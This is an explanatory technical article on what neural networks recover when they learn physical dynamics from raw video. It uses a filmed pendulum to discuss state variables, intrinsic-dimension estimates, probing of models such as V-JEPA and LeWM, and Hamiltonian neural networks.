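# What neural networks recover when they learn physical dynamics from raw video

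## What a network is given and what it could recover

A neural network that learns physical dynamics from raw video receives recordings of moving things, but not their positions or masses, the forces on them, or any equations. It trains by predicting or filling in parts of the recordings. Researchers then examine its predictions, or the numbers inside it, for signs of physics. Some hope for a machine that can watch an unfamiliar system and find the quantities that govern it. Others, mostly in robotics and video generation, want a world model, which is a learned model of how a scene changes that a program can use for prediction or planning. Both groups may say that a network has "learned physics", a phrase that covers quite different results.

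### A pendulum on film

Suppose a camera films a pendulum, a small weight swinging without friction on a light rigid rod 1 m long. At 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, each frame holds 49,152 numbers, but two numbers describe the motion: the rod's angle from the vertical (θ) and its angular velocity (ω), the rate at which that angle changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) make this comparison in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, for which they trained networks on footage of nine systems, from a single pendulum to a lava lamp and a flame.

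Angle and angular velocity are state variables: the smallest set of numbers that fixes how a system will move next. Other pairs would serve as well, but there would always be two of them, and that count is the system's intrinsic dimension, which Chen and colleagues estimated from the footage itself. Once the two values are known, gravity settles the rest. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Physical Pendulum* derives the equation of motion from the torque about the pivot:

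d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and L is the length of the rod. The mass of the bob drops out. The energy per kilogram, with v = Lω for the speed of the bob, is

E/m = ½v² + gL(1 − cos θ)

and it keeps its value throughout the swing, because the rod pulls at right angles to the motion and so does no work. A function of the state that behaves like this is a conserved quantity.

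When the pendulum is released from rest at 30 degrees, all its energy is potential and equals 9.81 × (1 − 0.866), or about 1.31 joules per kilogram. At the bottom all of it is kinetic, which gives a top speed of about 1.62 m/s. For points in between, ComPADRE's teaching page *The pendulum* gives v² = 2gL(cos θ − cos θ₀), where θ₀ is the release angle. The period for small swings is 2π√(L/g), almost exactly 2 seconds. The first correction for wider swings multiplies this by 1 + θ₀²/16, with θ₀ in radians, which gives 2.04 seconds at 30 degrees.

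A single frame contains 49,152 numbers, but they do not determine the state. When the rod is at 15 degrees on this swing, the bob is moving at 1.40 m/s, but the frame looks the same whether the bob is rising or falling. If the release angle is unknown, so is the speed. Chen and colleagues therefore gave their network two consecutive frames at a time. The difference between the frames carries the velocity, but it is small. At 60 frames a second, the bob moves at most 2.7 cm between frames, which is less than 1.5 pixels if the frame spans 2.5 m of the scene.

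### Five things a trained network might have recovered

| Possible result | What it means | On the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term forecast | Predicted frames lie close to the ones the camera records next | The rod's image a sixtieth of a second later |
| State variables | A small set of internal numbers fixes the coming motion | Angle and angular velocity, or an equivalent pair |
| Conserved quantity | Some function of those numbers stays constant during the motion | 1.31 J/kg at every point of the swing |
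| Persistence of hidden objects (object permanence) | Forecasts keep an object in existence while something hides it | The bob passes behind a board and comes out again |
| Law that holds in new conditions | The same rule gives the right motion out of distribution, outside the range of conditions in the training data | Correct swings from 90 degrees after training on 10 |

A network can have any one of these without the one below it. Forecasts are the easiest to get. The bob moves so little between frames that a program can predict the next frame well by copying the last one, and better by shifting the image by its latest displacement. Neither method isolates an angle. Chen and colleagues used both as baselines, and their network beat them, but it used 8,192 internal numbers with the state variables mixed in among them. When the researchers reduced those numbers directly to the intrinsic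 dimension, the forecasts broke down, and they needed a second network to extract the smaller set.

A network can learn a pendulum's state variables without learning its energy. Suppose a network represents angle and angular velocity perfectly, but its rule for the next step makes the velocity one part in a thousand too small. Its next frame would look identical to the real one. But if the network runs on its own output at 60 frames a second, after ten seconds the pendulum has lost about 45 per cent of its energy and swings out to 22 degrees instead of 30. Energy is a function of the two state variables, so anyone who knows the formula can compute it from them, but picking out that function from the endless others is a separate task. Chen and colleagues handled this themselves by training another small network, on examples labelled with the true energy, to compute it from the learned variables.

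If a board 40 cm wide covers the lowest part of the swing, the bob disappears behind it for about a quarter of a second, or 15 frames. A network that takes in only two frames at a time gets no trace of the bob for most of that time, so it could lose track of the bob even if it conserves energy to many decimal places whenever the pendulum is in full view. Tracking the bob behind the board requires some way to carry its state forward through frames that contain no evidence of it.

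A forecast might also have the bob emerge on the far side after half a second but at the wrong speed, preserving the object but not the law that governs its motion. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, found something similar in V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, when they compared its prediction error on possible and impossible events. On a benchmark called InfLevel, V-JEPA identified violations of object permanence 72.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for untrained networks, but showed no significant gain on gravity or on solidity, the rule that objects do not pass through one another. On another benchmark, GRASP, the same models beat untrained networks on gravity, by 74.9 to 55.3 per cent, so part of the failure may lie in how InfLevel poses the problem.

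The last row is the hardest to check using only the training data. For swings of up to 10 degrees, sin θ is so close to θ that a network could learn the simpler rule d²θ/dt² = −(g/L)θ and get the period wrong by only 0.2 per cent. That rule also has two state variables and conserves an energy of its own. For a pendulum released at 90 degrees, the true period is 2.37 seconds, but the simpler rule still gives 2.01, so after three swings the forecast is half a swing ahead.

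In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in systems it had not been trained on with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The search instead found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense; one depended on a single mass, through a cosine of a cosine. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true state (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The transformer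 was trained on coordinates, whereas a network that starts from pixels must first find the planets.

### Ways of training on video

Most of these networks contain an encoder, which turns a frame or clip into a list of internal numbers called a latent representation. The networks differ in the task that shapes those numbers.

The simplest task is to predict pixels. Chen and colleagues' network turned two frames into a latent representation, which a decoder turned into the next two frames. Training reduced the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. In a variant called masked prediction, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a clip. VideoMAE, a widely used family of models, hides most of the clip and reconstructs the missing pixels. This differs somewhat from forecasting, because when the frames on both sides of a gap are visible, the network may only need to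 interpolate, and it can interpolate a pendulum's motion without anything like the equation of motion.

V-JEPA also fills in hidden parts, but as latent representations. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) set out the design for video, and Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, scaled it up to more than a million hours of footage. Their system cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and drops some of them. The encoder E processes what is left, x. A predictor P, the part that forecasts missing or future representations, then estimates the representation of the dropped blocks, and training minimises

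‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

where y is the complete clip, Δ marks the places of the missing blocks, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. E′ is a copy of the encoder whose weights trail behind as a running average. It is there to block a cheat: if the encoder produced the same numbers for every video, prediction would be perfect and the representation worthless.

The advantage of this scheme is that the encoder can leave out details that are impossible to predict. If our pendulum hangs in front of a windy meadow, a pixel loss includes errors on every blade of grass, and nobody can forecast how each blade will move. A loss on representations lets the encoder drop the grass and keep the swing. But nothing in the formula separates grass from physics, so the encoder could also drop a faint decay in the width of the swing if that made prediction easier.

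Video diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to a video, step by step, until they can start from pure noise and produce a new clip. The training aims for convincing video, and any state variables the network represents are a by-product. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches and found no overall winner. A V-JEPA model did best on one benchmark and VideoMAE on the other, while the diffusion model was generally weaker.

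### Rollouts and probes

To forecast further than a step or two, researchers feed a model's own predictions back in as input. Errors accumulate during this process, called a rollout, as they did for the pendulum that lost 45 per cent of its energy. Assran and colleagues trained the robot-planning version of V-JEPA 2 partly on two-step rollouts to limit the accumulation. Chen and colleagues found that using fewer latent numbers could also help. For pendulums with two joined arms, rollouts that passed through 8,192 or 64 latent numbers degenerated into blur or empty background. Rollouts that passed through only as many numbers as the system has state variables stayed stable, even though their single-step forecasts were worse.

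Scoring a rollout by its pixels can mislead badly. If the bob covers 100 pixels, a sharp forecast that misplaces it by slightly more than its own width gets 200 pixels wrong, 100 where the bob should be and 100 where the forecast puts it. A forecast with no bob gets only 100 wrong. Chen and colleagues saw blank backgrounds score better than clear but slightly inaccurate pictures, so they also checked whether the pendulum's arms could still be measured in the predicted frames.

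Researchers usually examine the inside of a network with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, run labelled clips through it, and fit a weighted sum of the latent numbers to a known quantity, such as angular velocity. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder produces 1,408 latent numbers for each block of video, so a probe on their average over the clip needs 1,408 weights and a constant. Because a probe this simple can do little computing of its own, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on linear probes to find what is directly available in a representation. Stronger probes find more, but they may compute part of the result themselves. On one test by Punzo and colleagues, which credits a model only if it judges both videos of a matched pair correctly, V-JEPA's score rose from 47.5 per cent with a linear probe to 95.0 per cent with a probe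 that could compare moments in time.

Even a perfect linear probe shows only that the information is present. The probe and the network are trained separately, on different tasks, and Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, that nothing in the procedure connects the probe's success to the network's own output. He cites experiments in which probes decoded a good deal even from random features, and others in which they recovered a property that was useless for the network's task. The same could happen with video. A network trained to tell red pendulums from blue ones may well retain the rod's angle in its latent representation, because the angle is in the pixels, even though the answer never depends on it. Vafa and colleagues add that when a probe can decode several different descriptions of the state, it cannot show which of them the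 network uses.

Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires changing its representation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the information and checking whether the output gets worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this method and another, which transplants the relevant part of the representation from one input into another. For the pendulum, one would take the component that encodes angular velocity from a clip of a leftward swing, insert it while the network processes a rightward swing, and see whether the forecast reverses direction. If it does, the network uses what the probe found. If erasing the velocity doesn't change the forecast, the network probably makes it some other way, provided the erasure was complete, which is hard to guarantee.

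Designers also bring their own assumptions to these experiments. Chen and colleagues assumed no equations, but they supplied frames in pairs and rounded their estimates of the intrinsic dimension to even numbers because positions and velocities come in pairs. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had written his laws of motion into its architecture. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the planetary experiment, is mainly about such built-in preferences, or inductive biases. Assessing a report that a network has learned physics from video therefore requires knowing which of the five things the network recovered and how much of it people supplied in advance.

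## State variables: how many and which

A valid set of state variables is complete and has no redundancy. Complete means that the present values determine both the next values and what a camera would record. No redundancy means that no variable can be computed from the others. For the pendulum, angle and angular velocity meet both conditions. The angle alone is incomplete because it does not determine which way the pendulum is moving. Adding the height of the bob would make the set redundant, because the angle already determines the height.

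So do infinitely many other pairs. Write s for the list of state variables and F for the rule that turns the present state into the next one. Any smooth function φ with a smooth inverse gives new variables u = φ(s), which follow a rule of their own: convert u back into s, apply F, and convert the result into u again. To take an odd example, and ignoring units, one could keep the angle as p = θ and replace the angular velocity with q = ω + θ². The equation of motion then becomes

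dp/dt = q − p²

dq/dt = −(g/L) sin p + 2p(q − p²)

These equations give exactly the same swing as the usual ones, though physicists would not normally write them this way. A network that stored p and q would be correct, even though a linear probe could not recover ω from them exactly, because computing ω requires squaring.

Kinetic and potential energy, which Chen and colleagues suggest as an alternative pair of state variables for the pendulum, do not fully specify its state. On the swing released from 30 degrees, the bob has 0.98 joules per kilogram of kinetic energy and 0.33 of potential energy whenever it is 15 degrees from vertical, on either side and whether rising or falling. These four states have the same pair of energies, so the energies alone cannot determine how the bob will move next.

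### Counting variables in footage

Chen and colleagues count the variables before identifying them. They start with the two-frame forecasting network from the previous section, whose latent representation has 8,192 or 64 numbers. Each pair of frames gives one point in a space with that many dimensions. A pendulum can vary in only two ways, so its points lie on a two-dimensional surface within that space, curved like a crumpled sheet of paper. The intrinsic dimension of the system is the dimension of that surface.

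To measure it, they used a method that Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived from the distances between neighbouring points. The number of points within a small distance r of any given point grows as r to the power m, where m is the dimension. Doubling the distance takes in twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface and sixteen times as many in four dimensions. If T_j is the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

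m = [ (1/(k − 2)) × Σ ln(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1

Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1.00, 1.41, 1.73, 2.00 and 2.24. The logarithms of the last distance divided by each of the other four are 0.80, 0.46, 0.26 and 0.11, which add up to 1.63. Dividing by 3 gives 0.54, and the reciprocal is 1.84, so the points probably lie on a surface. In four dimensions most of the room in a ball is near its edge, so the neighbours would bunch together at distances more like 1.00, 1.19, 1.32, 1.41 and 1.50. The same calculation then gives about 3.7. (Chen and colleagues' preprint prints the formula without the reciprocal, which would turn 1.84 into 0.54.)

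An estimate from one point is very noisy. Levina and Bickel approximate its variance as m²/(k − 3) for dimension m and k neighbours, so with 20 neighbours in four dimensions the standard deviation is almost 1. They therefore averaged the estimates over all points and over values of k from 10 to 20.

Even with averaging, the method tends to underestimate high dimensions, because a small ball rarely contains enough points. Noise can raise the estimate. In one of Levina and Bickel's simulations, 100 highly correlated points looked like a line, but 2,000 filled out the space around it. For a video of a hand rotating along a single curve, the estimate was 3.1. They found this reasonable because representing a solid hand in flat pictures takes several basic views. But a curve is one-dimensional whatever space it bends through, so the example also shows that the estimate can differ from the number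 of things that are changing.

### Nine systems, six with a known answer

Six of Chen and colleagues' nine systems have a known number of state variables. Circular motion, a single pendulum and a reaction-diffusion system (waves of chemical concentration) have two each. A double pendulum, with one arm hanging from another, has four, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. A swing stick, a desk sculpture that moves in a similar way, also has four. A double pendulum with one arm that can stretch has six, because that arm's length and its rate of change are also state variables. Nobody knows the right number for the other three: a lava lamp, flames, and an air dancer, the inflatable figure that flaps outside car dealerships.

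Chen and colleagues called their estimates highly accurate for all the known systems after rounding them to even numbers. Columbia Engineering's 2022 announcement of the published version gave the raw estimate for the double pendulum as 4.7, which the researchers rounded to 4 rather than 5. Rounding to even numbers suits mechanics but can fail elsewhere. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) applied the same estimator to a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder and got 2.52. They rounded this to the nearest whole number, 3, instead of the nearest even number, 2, and 3 agrees with earlier mathematical analyses of that flow.

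The original method did less well in a later test. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, reran it on all nine systems and compared it with their own network, TIDE, which favours variables that change smoothly. Lipson also worked on the original study. The estimates below are averages over three splits of the data.

| System | True number | Original method, rerun | TIDE |
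|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-diffusion | 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Flames | Unknown | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The rerun gets the two-variable systems right, and 3.52 still rounds to 4. But its estimate of 4.46 for the elastic pendulum rounds to 4 under either rule, where Chen and colleagues had reported 6. A network built using the rerun's estimate would have two variables too few. Part of the gap may come from using a 64-number latent representation for every system. Huang and colleagues averaged the estimates from 64-number and 8,192-number representations and got 4.39 for a real double pendulum. The estimator also tends to underestimate,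 which is consistent with the gap, although it came close to the true value in five dimensions in Levina and Bickel's own simulations.

TIDE's estimates of 4.02 and 6.00 are impressive, but they don't confirm Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson's suggestion that smoothness made the difference, because TIDE also uses a different estimator. That estimator, DANCo, uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances. Running DANCo on the original network's latent representations would separate the two effects.

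The estimates vary much more for systems with no known answer. Columbia Engineering reported 8 variables for the air dancer, 8 for the lava lamp and 24 for the flames, between 1.6 and 3 times what TIDE found in the same footage. Chen and colleagues argued that the ranking was sensible, and the flames have the highest count each time. But the absolute numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on the network and the estimator, and they reflect how varied a particular recording is (for the flames, a holiday fireplace video) rather than combustion in general.

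### From the number to the variables

Once Chen and colleagues had a count of the system's state variables, they trained a second network on the latent representations of the first. Its encoder compresses each representation into that many numbers, which they call "neural state variables", and its decoder reconstructs the representation from them. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. To forecast, they use the second decoder to expand the variables into the larger representation and the first decoder to turn that into frames.

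This procedure does not favour an angle over any other label for the same states. To test whether the neural state variables contained the physical quantities, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to compute those quantities from them, using labels for 30 per cent of the data. For the single pendulum, the errors were about 6 degrees in angle and 43 degrees per second in angular velocity. When they instead used the two directions in which the 8,192 numbers varied most, the errors were 20 degrees and 135 degrees per second. The learned variables were clearly better than this linear summary, but far from a precise measurement. For the double pendulum, the errors were about 10 degrees in each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second in the angular velocities.

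The variables were hard to recognise. According to Columbia Engineering, two of the four for the double pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. This is expected when the training leaves the choice of variables open. If two runs both capture the full state, a function converts one set of variables into the other, and they describe the same physics. The announcement, however, presented the different variables as "alternative physics", and Lipson wondered whether intelligent aliens might describe the universe in other terms.

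The second network had to reconstruct each moment correctly, but it did not have to give its variables similar values at neighbouring moments. The variables often jumped while the pendulum moved steadily. They could not be differentiated across these jumps, so they were of little use for writing an equation of motion.

Huang and colleagues dealt with this by adding two terms to the second network's training. One penalises successive states that lie further apart than a set threshold. The network could satisfy that term by putting every state at the same point, so the other term spreads the states evenly over the available space. They then trained another network to represent the rate of change of the variables, dV/dt = F(V), and searched for equilibria, the points where F is zero and the system stays at rest. For the spring and both pendulums, they found the correct resting position, even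 though it need not have appeared in the training footage.

The network's variables also yield estimates of how fast each system oscillates when slightly disturbed. This is an especially good test because the frequency is the same in any smooth set of variables, including unfamiliar ones. The estimates were roughly right. For the single pendulum, the estimate was 5.16 radians per second, compared with 5.43 in theory. For a mass on a spring it was 10.6, compared with 8.9, and for the double pendulum's two frequencies it was 16.1 and 6.9, compared with 14.0 and 6.4. The method assumes that the system changes continuously, so it cannot yet handle collisions, and that the footage covers enough of the possible states.

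TIDE penalises rapid changes more directly, through the first four differences between successive values, and learns to predict the next state at the same time. Its variables are much smoother than the original ones, as expected from this training. Their resemblance to human variables improved less consistently. Mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for the single pendulum. For the double and elastic pendulums, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

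Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson could, however, find formulas for TIDE's variables, which they could not do for the original ones. The first variable for the single pendulum is approximately

(0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

This is a smooth function of the angle, but a physicist would be unlikely to choose it. Requiring smoothness rules out labels that jump but still allows every smooth relabelling.

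Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, got closer to the textbook variables without reconstructing any pixels. Their method, DySIB, compresses each of two consecutive short windows of video into a small set of numbers. Training rewards information that the two sets share and penalises information that each set keeps about its own frames. On Chen and colleagues' pendulum videos, with two-frame windows and two numbers per window, the states formed a ring, as they should, because a pendulum that turns full circle returns to its starting angle. Position around the ring corresponded to the pendulum's angle, and distance from the centre to its angular velocity.

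DySIB has assumptions built in. The same encoder processes past and future, and the predictor only adds a small change to the present state, as a differential equation would. Martini and colleagues acknowledge that these choices help, and so far they have shown the result only for this one simulated system.

Real footage also contains movement unrelated to the system. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) addresses moving backgrounds and temporary obstructions with a network that can attend to the whole clip at once. It then selects the latent numbers that correlate best with physical quantities, and trains the model so that nearby trajectories converge, which keeps errors from growing in a rollout. This training assumes that the physical system's trajectories also converge. That suits a system with friction, but the trajectories of a frictionless pendulum do not converge, and those of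 a chaotic double pendulum move apart.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the choice of variables further. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations are enough to determine it, though researchers can often show only that it is identifiable up to some relabelling. In *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026), an existing method, CITRIS, separated the angles of two pendulums in the same image but returned each in a smoothly distorted form. The paper's own method, SPEED-AE, reduced the distortion to a linear function, in effect a change of scale and zero point. A third method, SINDyAE, recovered one angle and missed the other in all ten runs. The two pendulums moved identically except for a delay, so SINDyAE may have learned their shared motion and a way to convert one pendulum's motion into the other's.

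*Physics from Video* (2026) examines when footage determines a law for a single changing quantity, such as an angle, the brightness of a shape or the radius of a circle. It assumes that the law is linear and second-order, meaning that it involves acceleration. This assumption also helps identify the variable, because if θ obeys a linear equation, so does 2θ, but θ³ generally does not. Models that assume a conserved energy restrict the choice differently, but exclude friction.

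### Why velocity is harder than position

Chen and colleagues' regressions did worst on velocity, and in some models velocity is missing from the latent representation altogether. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that it is missing when the encoder processes one frame at a time. Their main example is LeWorldModel (LeWM), a 2026 world model that predicts the latent representation of the next frame from recent frames and an action.

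Let q be the configuration of the scene, meaning all its positions and angles. A renderer without motion blur draws the frame from q alone, so the frame is g(q). An encoder E then produces z = E(g(q)), so z and anything computed from it also depend only on q. If the same configuration can occur with different velocities, as when a pendulum passes 15 degrees on the way up and on the way down, no function of z gives the velocity. This holds for any encoder, however large or well trained.

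Leaving velocity out of z also limits forecasts. If the predictor receives only z and the action, it minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the possible next representations. At 15 degrees and 1.40 metres per second, the bob will move 2.3 cm up or down its arc by the next frame. If both directions are equally likely, the best forecast is the average of the two resulting representations. Planning towards a goal image has a similar problem, because a single picture of the pendulum hanging straight down doesn't show whether the bob is at rest or moving fast.

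The proof does not cover models that combine several frames before forming the representation. Chen and colleagues' network takes frames in pairs, and V-JEPA's blocks each span two frames, though such encoders may still represent speed and direction poorly. The proof also does not apply to PlaNet and Dreamer, two older world models for control, because they carry a memory from frame to frame. Nor does it apply to systems in which position determines velocity, such as a wheel that always turns one way at a fixed speed. Real cameras are a partial exception because motion blur reveals speed, although a plain streak does not show which way the object moved.

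The proof shows that LeWM's representation of each frame lacks velocity. It does not show that LeWM's forecasts must ignore velocity, because the predictor can take three frames as input. Whether the forecasts ignore it has to be tested by experiment.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the released versions of LeWM for four benchmarks: PushT, in which an agent pushes a block; Reacher, a two-jointed arm; Cube; and TwoRoom. The probes predicted position with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98. For velocity, R² was slightly below zero on all four, no better than always guessing the average. An earlier version of the test gave 0.86, but only because neighbouring frames from the same episode were in both the training and the test data.

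The proof guarantees this failure only for single frames, but the probes also failed when they received the representations of two or three consecutive frames. If a probe can read the position in each frame, subtracting one from the other should give the velocity. The position estimates may be too imprecise for this. An R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of about 22 per cent of the spread in positions, which may be larger than the movement between frames. The choice of benchmarks may also contribute to the failure. In PushT, the default damping is so strong that objects do not coast, so a model gains little from tracking their velocity. On simpler systems that the researchers built themselves, probes on pairs of frames did find velocity, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.91.

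They also tested the forecasts directly, using pairs of situations with identical current frames but opposite velocities. The model rolled out a forecast from each with no further input, and they divided the distance between the two forecasts by the distance between the real outcomes. A ratio of 1 means that the forecasts separated as much as the real outcomes did. For models that saw only the current frame, the ratio was exactly zero in all six settings, as it had to be, because a network given the same input produces the same output.

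The result for the released PushT model is more informative because that model could use earlier frames. Its ratio was 0.0087, and it got the direction right 47.5 per cent of the time, even though the real outcomes were more than 230 pixels apart. However, the researchers had switched off damping for this test, so the physics differed from that in the model's training data.

The proposed repair, TI-JEPA, divides the latent representation into two parts. One part encodes the configuration from a single frame, and the other encodes motion from the differences between the configuration codes of the last three frames. The part of the network that processes these differences has no constant terms, so a frozen picture always produces a motion code of zero. The predictor must forecast both parts.

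On a simulated pendulum, the motion code had a correlation of 0.88 with the true velocity. On CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the correlation was 0.30 with a small encoder but 0.91 with a larger encoder of a different type. In a task that required stopping at a goal, TI-JEPA ended 55 per cent closer to it than a one-frame model on the pendulum and 64 per cent closer on CartPole.

TI-JEPA uses three frames, though, so it is fairer to compare it with a model that also uses three, and its advantage then mostly disappears. In a separate set of runs, the ordinary three-frame model finished closer to the goal on the pendulum (0.153 against 0.175) and on a freely moving ball (0.234 against 0.276). TI-JEPA did better only on CartPole (0.175 against 0.240). Most of the benefit seems to come from simply using earlier frames, although the separate motion code makes it easier to check what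 the model has learned.

Results on the established benchmarks were weaker. In PushT, no model moved the block more than 4 of the roughly 120 pixels required. On Reacher, TI-JEPA's motion code predicted the arm's actual angular velocity no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to the random forces that drove the arm in the training data. Reversing the velocity changed TI-JEPA's forecasts far more than those of the three-frame model, but the forecasts moved apart more than twice as far as the real outcomes did, and in the right direction only 52.5 per cent of the time.

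## Conserved quantities

The energy of the frictionless pendulum is a conserved quantity because it stays the same throughout a swing: C(s(t)) = C(s(0)) at every time t, where C is the energy and s is the state. A conserved quantity must also differ between at least some of the paths the system can follow, or any fixed number would qualify. Energy meets this condition, since a swing from 10 degrees has 0.15 joules per kilogram and one from 30 degrees has 1.31.

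If a system's energy E is conserved, so is E². By the chain rule, d(E²)/dt = 2E × dE/dt, which is zero whenever dE/dt is zero. The same holds for the logarithm of the energy or any other smooth function of it. Footage of a pendulum shows which states belong to the same swing, and any rule that gives each swing its own number is a conserved quantity. More footage can't distinguish E from E², because both fit every frame equally well. Choosing E requires a further criterion, such as a role in the equation of motion.

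Reports that a network "learns conservation laws" can mean three different things. The designer may have assumed that some quantity is conserved and built a network that cannot violate this. The network may then have learned which function of the state that quantity is. Or the method may have discovered that a conserved quantity exists, which is harder because it must also be able to report that there is none. A pendulum with friction is a good test of this because it loses energy. If a method reports a conserved quantity for it as readily as for a frictionless pendulum, the method has only returned its designer's assumption.

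### Networks that obey Hamilton's equations

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, made the assumption openly. They used Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes a state by positions q and momenta p and derives the motion from a single function H(q, p), usually the energy:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For one kilogram of pendulum, q is the angle, p is L²ω, and H is p²/(2L²) + gL(1 − cos q). The first equation then gives dq/dt = ω and the second gives dp/dt = −gL sin q, which together are the equation of motion from the first section. Conservation follows in one line:

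dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This holds for any H, but if q and p are known, only one H, up to an added constant, gives the right timing. Replacing E with E², for example, multiplies every rate of change by 2E, so the pendulum released from 30 degrees would trace the same path at about 2.6 times the correct speed.

An ordinary network for this task takes in q and p and outputs their two rates of change. A Hamiltonian Neural Network (HNN) outputs one number, H, and computes its slopes with respect to q and p. Training minimises the amount by which the observed motion violates Hamilton's equations:

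‖∂H/∂p − dq/dt‖ + ‖∂H/∂q + dp/dt‖

Even with random weights, such a network conserves its own H, apart from small numerical integration errors. Training only determines which function H is.

On a simulated mass and spring, the Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) and an ordinary network fitted the test data about equally well, but over long forecasts the mean squared error in energy was 0.00038 for the HNN and 0.17 for the ordinary network. On measurements from a real pendulum with a little friction, the ordinary network fitted the motion better, with a test loss of 0.0022, compared with 0.0060 for the HNN. The HNN predicted roughly constant energy although the real pendulum was losing energy. Greydanus and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation.

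They also tried the method on video: 200 simulated clips of a pendulum, each 100 frames long, with swings of up to 30 degrees. An encoder turned each pair of consecutive frames, shrunk to 28 by 28 grey pixels, into two latent numbers, z_q and z_p, and a decoder turned these back into frames. The training loss had three terms. One was the HNN loss, with z_q and z_p as position and momentum. Another was the pixel error of the reconstructed frames. The third pushed z_p towards the rate of change of z_q:

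‖z_p(t) − (z_q(t+1) − z_q(t))‖

(The paper prints the difference in brackets the other way round, which would reverse the sign of z_p.)

This last term builds in a lot of physics. If z_p equals the rate of change of z_q, Hamilton's first equation becomes ∂H/∂z_p = z_p, whose only solutions are H = ½z_p² + V(z_q), where V depends on position alone. This is the textbook form of mechanical energy, kinetic plus potential, and it rules out E² as the learned H. The network still has to learn V and how to read the angle from the frames.

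The Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) trained on pixels stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames, while the pendulum predicted by the ordinary network lost energy. The HNN's energy error was 0.00015, compared with 0.0093 for the ordinary network. So the HNN learned which function to conserve, but its designers had already specified that such a function exists, the number of state variables and the form of the kinetic energy.

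### Testing whether the latent motion is Hamiltonian

*Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (Toth, Jaegle and colleagues, 2019) removed the last two of these assumptions. The network, HGN, encodes a whole clip into a latent state for its first frame. Half of the numbers in this state serve as positions and half as momenta, and the pendulum's state has 512 numbers instead of two. A second network computes H from the state, Hamilton's equations advance the state in time, and a decoder draws each frame from the positions alone.

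How constant HGN's learned H stays depends on the method used to step forward in time. HGN normally uses the leapfrog method, which updates the momenta by half a step, the positions by a full step, and the momenta by another half. On a test clip of a mass and spring, the variance of the learned H was about 0.00007 with leapfrog and 0.012 with the simpler Euler method, which updates both at once.

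Toth and colleagues trained the Hamiltonian Generative Network (HGN) and the pixel version of the Hamiltonian Neural Network (HNN) on 50,000 clips of each of four systems. The HNN's learned Hamiltonian often collapsed to zero, and its forecast became a single still image. This can easily happen because keeping both latent numbers at zero can reduce the HNN loss and the momentum term to zero, so only the pixel error penalizes the collapse. HGN reproduced the motion on all four systems.

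HGN's freedom to choose its coordinates also makes the energy ambiguous again. For example, a mass on a spring that advances through its cycle by one radian per second can be described by its phase Q and by P = E², where E is its energy. If H = P, Hamilton's equations give dQ/dt = 1 and dP/dt = 0, which is the correct motion. The squared energy therefore serves as the Hamiltonian in these coordinates, just as the energy does in the usual ones.

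A model can keep H constant and produce accurate frames even when its latent motion does not match the real system. *SyMetric* (Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model whose latent state includes a clock. Its H only advances the clock, and its decoder has memorised the frame for each time. This model would produce perfect frames while H stayed constant.

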